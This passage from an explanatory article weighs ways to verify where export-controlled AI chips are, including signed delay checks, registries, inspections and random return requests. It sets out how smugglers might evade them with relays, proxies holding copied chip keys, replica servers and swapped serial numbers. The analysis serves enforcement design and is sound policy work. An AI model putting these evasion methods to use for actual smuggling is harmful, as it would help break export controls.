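The comparison is more useful if the verifier challenges every chip at the same moment. Honest chips sign in parallel, but a proxy has to produce all 1,000 signatures itself. If each took a millisecond, a proxy with 32 processor cores would need about 31 milliseconds and miss a 10-millisecond limit. The smuggler could cheaply meet the limit by adding a few servers. A relay would pass this test without any extra equipment, because the real chips in Shanghai also sign in parallel.

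A sudden change in a chip's usual delay may show that someone has moved it, even if every reply still meets the threshold. Internet providers can also change the delay by rerouting traffic, so the verifier would need to check whether delays to other machines in the same building had changed too.

Missed checks can expose a relay, because a chip cannot sign while it is packed for shipping and will miss every check in transit. If 500 chips stopped answering together for two days and then resumed with slightly slower responses, an inspection would be justified. A proxy that holds the chips' keys can answer throughout the journey, so it leaves no such gap. In either case, if the chips went straight to Shanghai before their first check, there would be no earlier record to compare.

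Copying a chip's key can expose the smuggler, because two devices then share one identity. If someone in Shanghai asked NVIDIA's attestation service to verify the real GPU while the proxy was answering from Tokyo, the service might receive the same identity from two places. The smuggler can avoid this by never letting the real chip attest, but a buyer who wants confidential computing may object, because it relies on attestation.

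### GPUs on Chinese addresses

Some operators reveal their chips by accident. In October 2026, the security company Lava found 32 NVIDIA B300 GPUs through monitoring pages that operators had left open to the internet, according to The Vanguard USA's *Exposed GPU monitors reveal Nvidia B300s on China IPs* (2026). The pages showed each GPU's model and unique identifier, and IP address databases placed the GPUs in China. In all, Lava found 4,724 NVIDIA GPUs at IP addresses listed as Chinese, including 374 Blackwell GPUs.

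If a verifier could match those identifiers to its own records, it could check whether any of the GPUs had recently passed a location check in Tokyo. A match would be evidence of a relay or a proxy. Copying the key would not have prevented the match, because the data came from the GPU's own monitoring software. But Lava warns that a proxy, VPN or tunnel could send traffic through China while the hardware is elsewhere. Its finding does not prove that anyone broke export controls, and an operator can stop the leak by closing the page.

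Finished AI models provide much vaguer evidence. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers allege DeepSeek, Kimi, and other Chinese AI models were trained* reports that a group called UnemploymentLabs matched patterns in published models to the number of processor units in Blackwell GPUs. The patterns come from the random numbers that GPUs generate at the start of training. They indicate a family of chips, but not which individual chips a company used or where they were, so the company could have rented them abroad.

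### A registry of expected sites

The verifier needs to know where each chip is supposed to be. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) proposes that companies notify the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that enforces export controls, whenever they export, re-export or transfer ownership of a controlled chip.

Avellar and Grunewald explain that licence applications and export filings show how many chips a customer has received over time but not how many are on site today. BIS requires inventory logs and twice-yearly reports from data centres in its Validated End User programme, and could extend that requirement to others.

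A registry can reveal implausible claims, but it will not expose a proxy at the registered address. AI Frontiers cites a Bloomberg report that more than 8,000 AI chips worth $300 million reached Russia in six months through an Indian pharmaceutical company. A registry entry showing that many AI chips at a drug company would have been a good reason to visit the company. The main weakness is coverage, because BIS would depend on foreign resellers and governments to report later sales.

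### Sending someone to look

An inspector can compare the serial numbers in a data centre with those in the registry, but a match does not prove that the registered chips are there. In a 2026 indictment, US prosecutors allege that three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro conspired to smuggle chips to China. According to Avellar and Grunewald, the scheme used non-working replica servers, with manufacturer labels and serial-number stickers, to replace equipment that had already left. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from the site's local law firm during an inspection.

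Avellar and Grunewald suggest screening chips by serial number first, then having a powered-on chip prove its identity cryptographically. The inspector should generate the challenge and disconnect the server from the network beforehand, because a replica in Tokyo could otherwise forward the challenge to the real chip in Shanghai. A hidden radio could also forward it, so the inspector may need a Faraday cage too, as Bengio and colleagues proposed for identity cards. The inspector could also time the answer, since a round trip between the two cities over fibre takes at least 17.6 milliseconds.

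A replica containing a copied key would still answer correctly. The inspector could expose it by opening the server or by giving the GPU a computing task too large for a small hidden processor to finish. The smuggler would then need a powerful GPU in Tokyo for each one the inspector might test, which would remove much of the profit from moving the originals.

Avellar and Grunewald also propose that BIS pick serial numbers at random and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to a nearby US embassy or similar office. If 10% of an operator's chips were missing, 30 random requests would have a 96% chance of including at least one of them. Data centres already replace faulty GPUs, at a rate of about 0.45% a year in one group of 1,056.

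A smuggler might be able to meet the deadline by flying a single chip from Shanghai to Tokyo within a day. Requiring an established courier would make this harder, and asking for many chips at once would make it harder still. Embassy staff would also need secure storage and enough training to spot replicas and swapped serial numbers.

NVIDIA plans its own checks of customer sites after delivery, but CBS News does not report how often staff will visit or whether they will have chips sign anything. NVIDIA is well placed to run a signing test because it issues the certificates, but it would be inspecting its own customers. Avellar and Grunewald would have BIS or auditors it accredits do the on-site inspections.

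### Two assessments of delay checks and inspections

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University published a report by Feldgoise, Miller and Dohmen with an accompanying cost-benefit analysis. The report names ping-based checks and physical inspections as the two best methods for checking chip location and finds pings more cost-effective. It recommends a ping-based system with a small number of inspections.

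Avellar and Grunewald give both methods their top rating for effectiveness in their paper, which IAPS first published in August 2026. They estimate that the delay check would cost under $1 million for firmware, plus the $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for servers mentioned earlier. They describe on-site inspections as labour-intensive and costly but give no figure.

| Method | Effectiveness rating | How an operator might cheat |
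|---|---|---|
| Export documents | Low | Forge papers or hide who owns a company |
| Fixed video cameras | Medium | Replace the live picture with AI-generated video |
| Video tour directed by an auditor | Medium | Fake the video in real time |
| On-site inspection | High | Set up replica servers |
| Random return requests | High | Send a replica or swap serial numbers |
| Delay check | High | Add delay, use a faster line or take over a landmark |

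Avellar and Grunewald's list of ways to cheat a delay check omits the most serious one, a proxy with a copied key. They also describe pings as "empty messages", which any computer can answer. They propose a chip registry and more landmarks, but neither would stop a proxy at the registered address. Their high rating is reasonable for a check that times signed replies from a chip that keeps its key secret.

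Avellar and Grunewald would send inspectors to high-risk exports as well as to sites where the delay check finds an anomaly. A successful proxy produces no anomaly, so inspections triggered only by anomalies would miss it. The verifier therefore has to inspect some sites that pass the delay check.

### Is an imperfect check worth having?

BIS has a relatively small budget, and Avellar and Grunewald think even the $450 million the Trump administration has requested for fiscal year 2027 would not fully close the agency's resource gap. They argue that a check that can be evaded can still be useful if it makes smuggling more expensive.

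Hoefer (2025) disagrees in *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage*. He argues that smugglers could fairly easily disable pings or route them through proxy networks, while honest companies would bear the burden of unproven systems and false alarms. He calls the likely result "regulatory theater".

His technical objection is too broad, because a relay adds delay and a disabled chip fails the check. The concern about false reassurance is stronger.

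In a hypothetical example, 20 of 1,000 sites have diverted their chips, and BIS can carry out 30 inspections. If it chose sites at random, it would visit an average of 0.6 diverting sites. If a delay check flagged 15 of the 20 diverting sites and 10 honest ones, inspectors could visit all 25 and find the 15, with five inspections left over.

The other five guilty sites use proxies and pass the delay check. If BIS spreads its remaining visits evenly among the 975 sites that passed, each proxy site has a 0.5% chance of a visit, down from 3% without the check. The check has helped BIS catch most smugglers but made the most capable ones less likely to be caught. BIS could reduce this problem by reserving more visits for passing sites, especially those with many chips.

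A false pass could also affect legal responsibility. Under current US rules, NVIDIA and server makers are generally not liable for what happens after a distributor resells their chips unless they know the reseller intends to divert them. Warning signs create a duty to ask questions. A long record of passes might help a seller argue that it saw no such signs, even if it had other reasons for suspicion.

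Nuclear inspectors have faced a similar problem. The International Atomic Energy Agency once relied heavily on routine checks of facilities, which contributed to its failure to detect Iraq's secret weapons programme in the late 1980s and early 1990s. It later began considering a much broader range of information about each country.

People who work with the chips could reveal a relay or proxy. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) includes whistleblowers and staff interviews among its layers of verification. If 1,000 GPUs were moved out of a Tokyo data center, a copied key in Osaka could still answer every challenge, but the employees who packed the GPUs would know they were gone.
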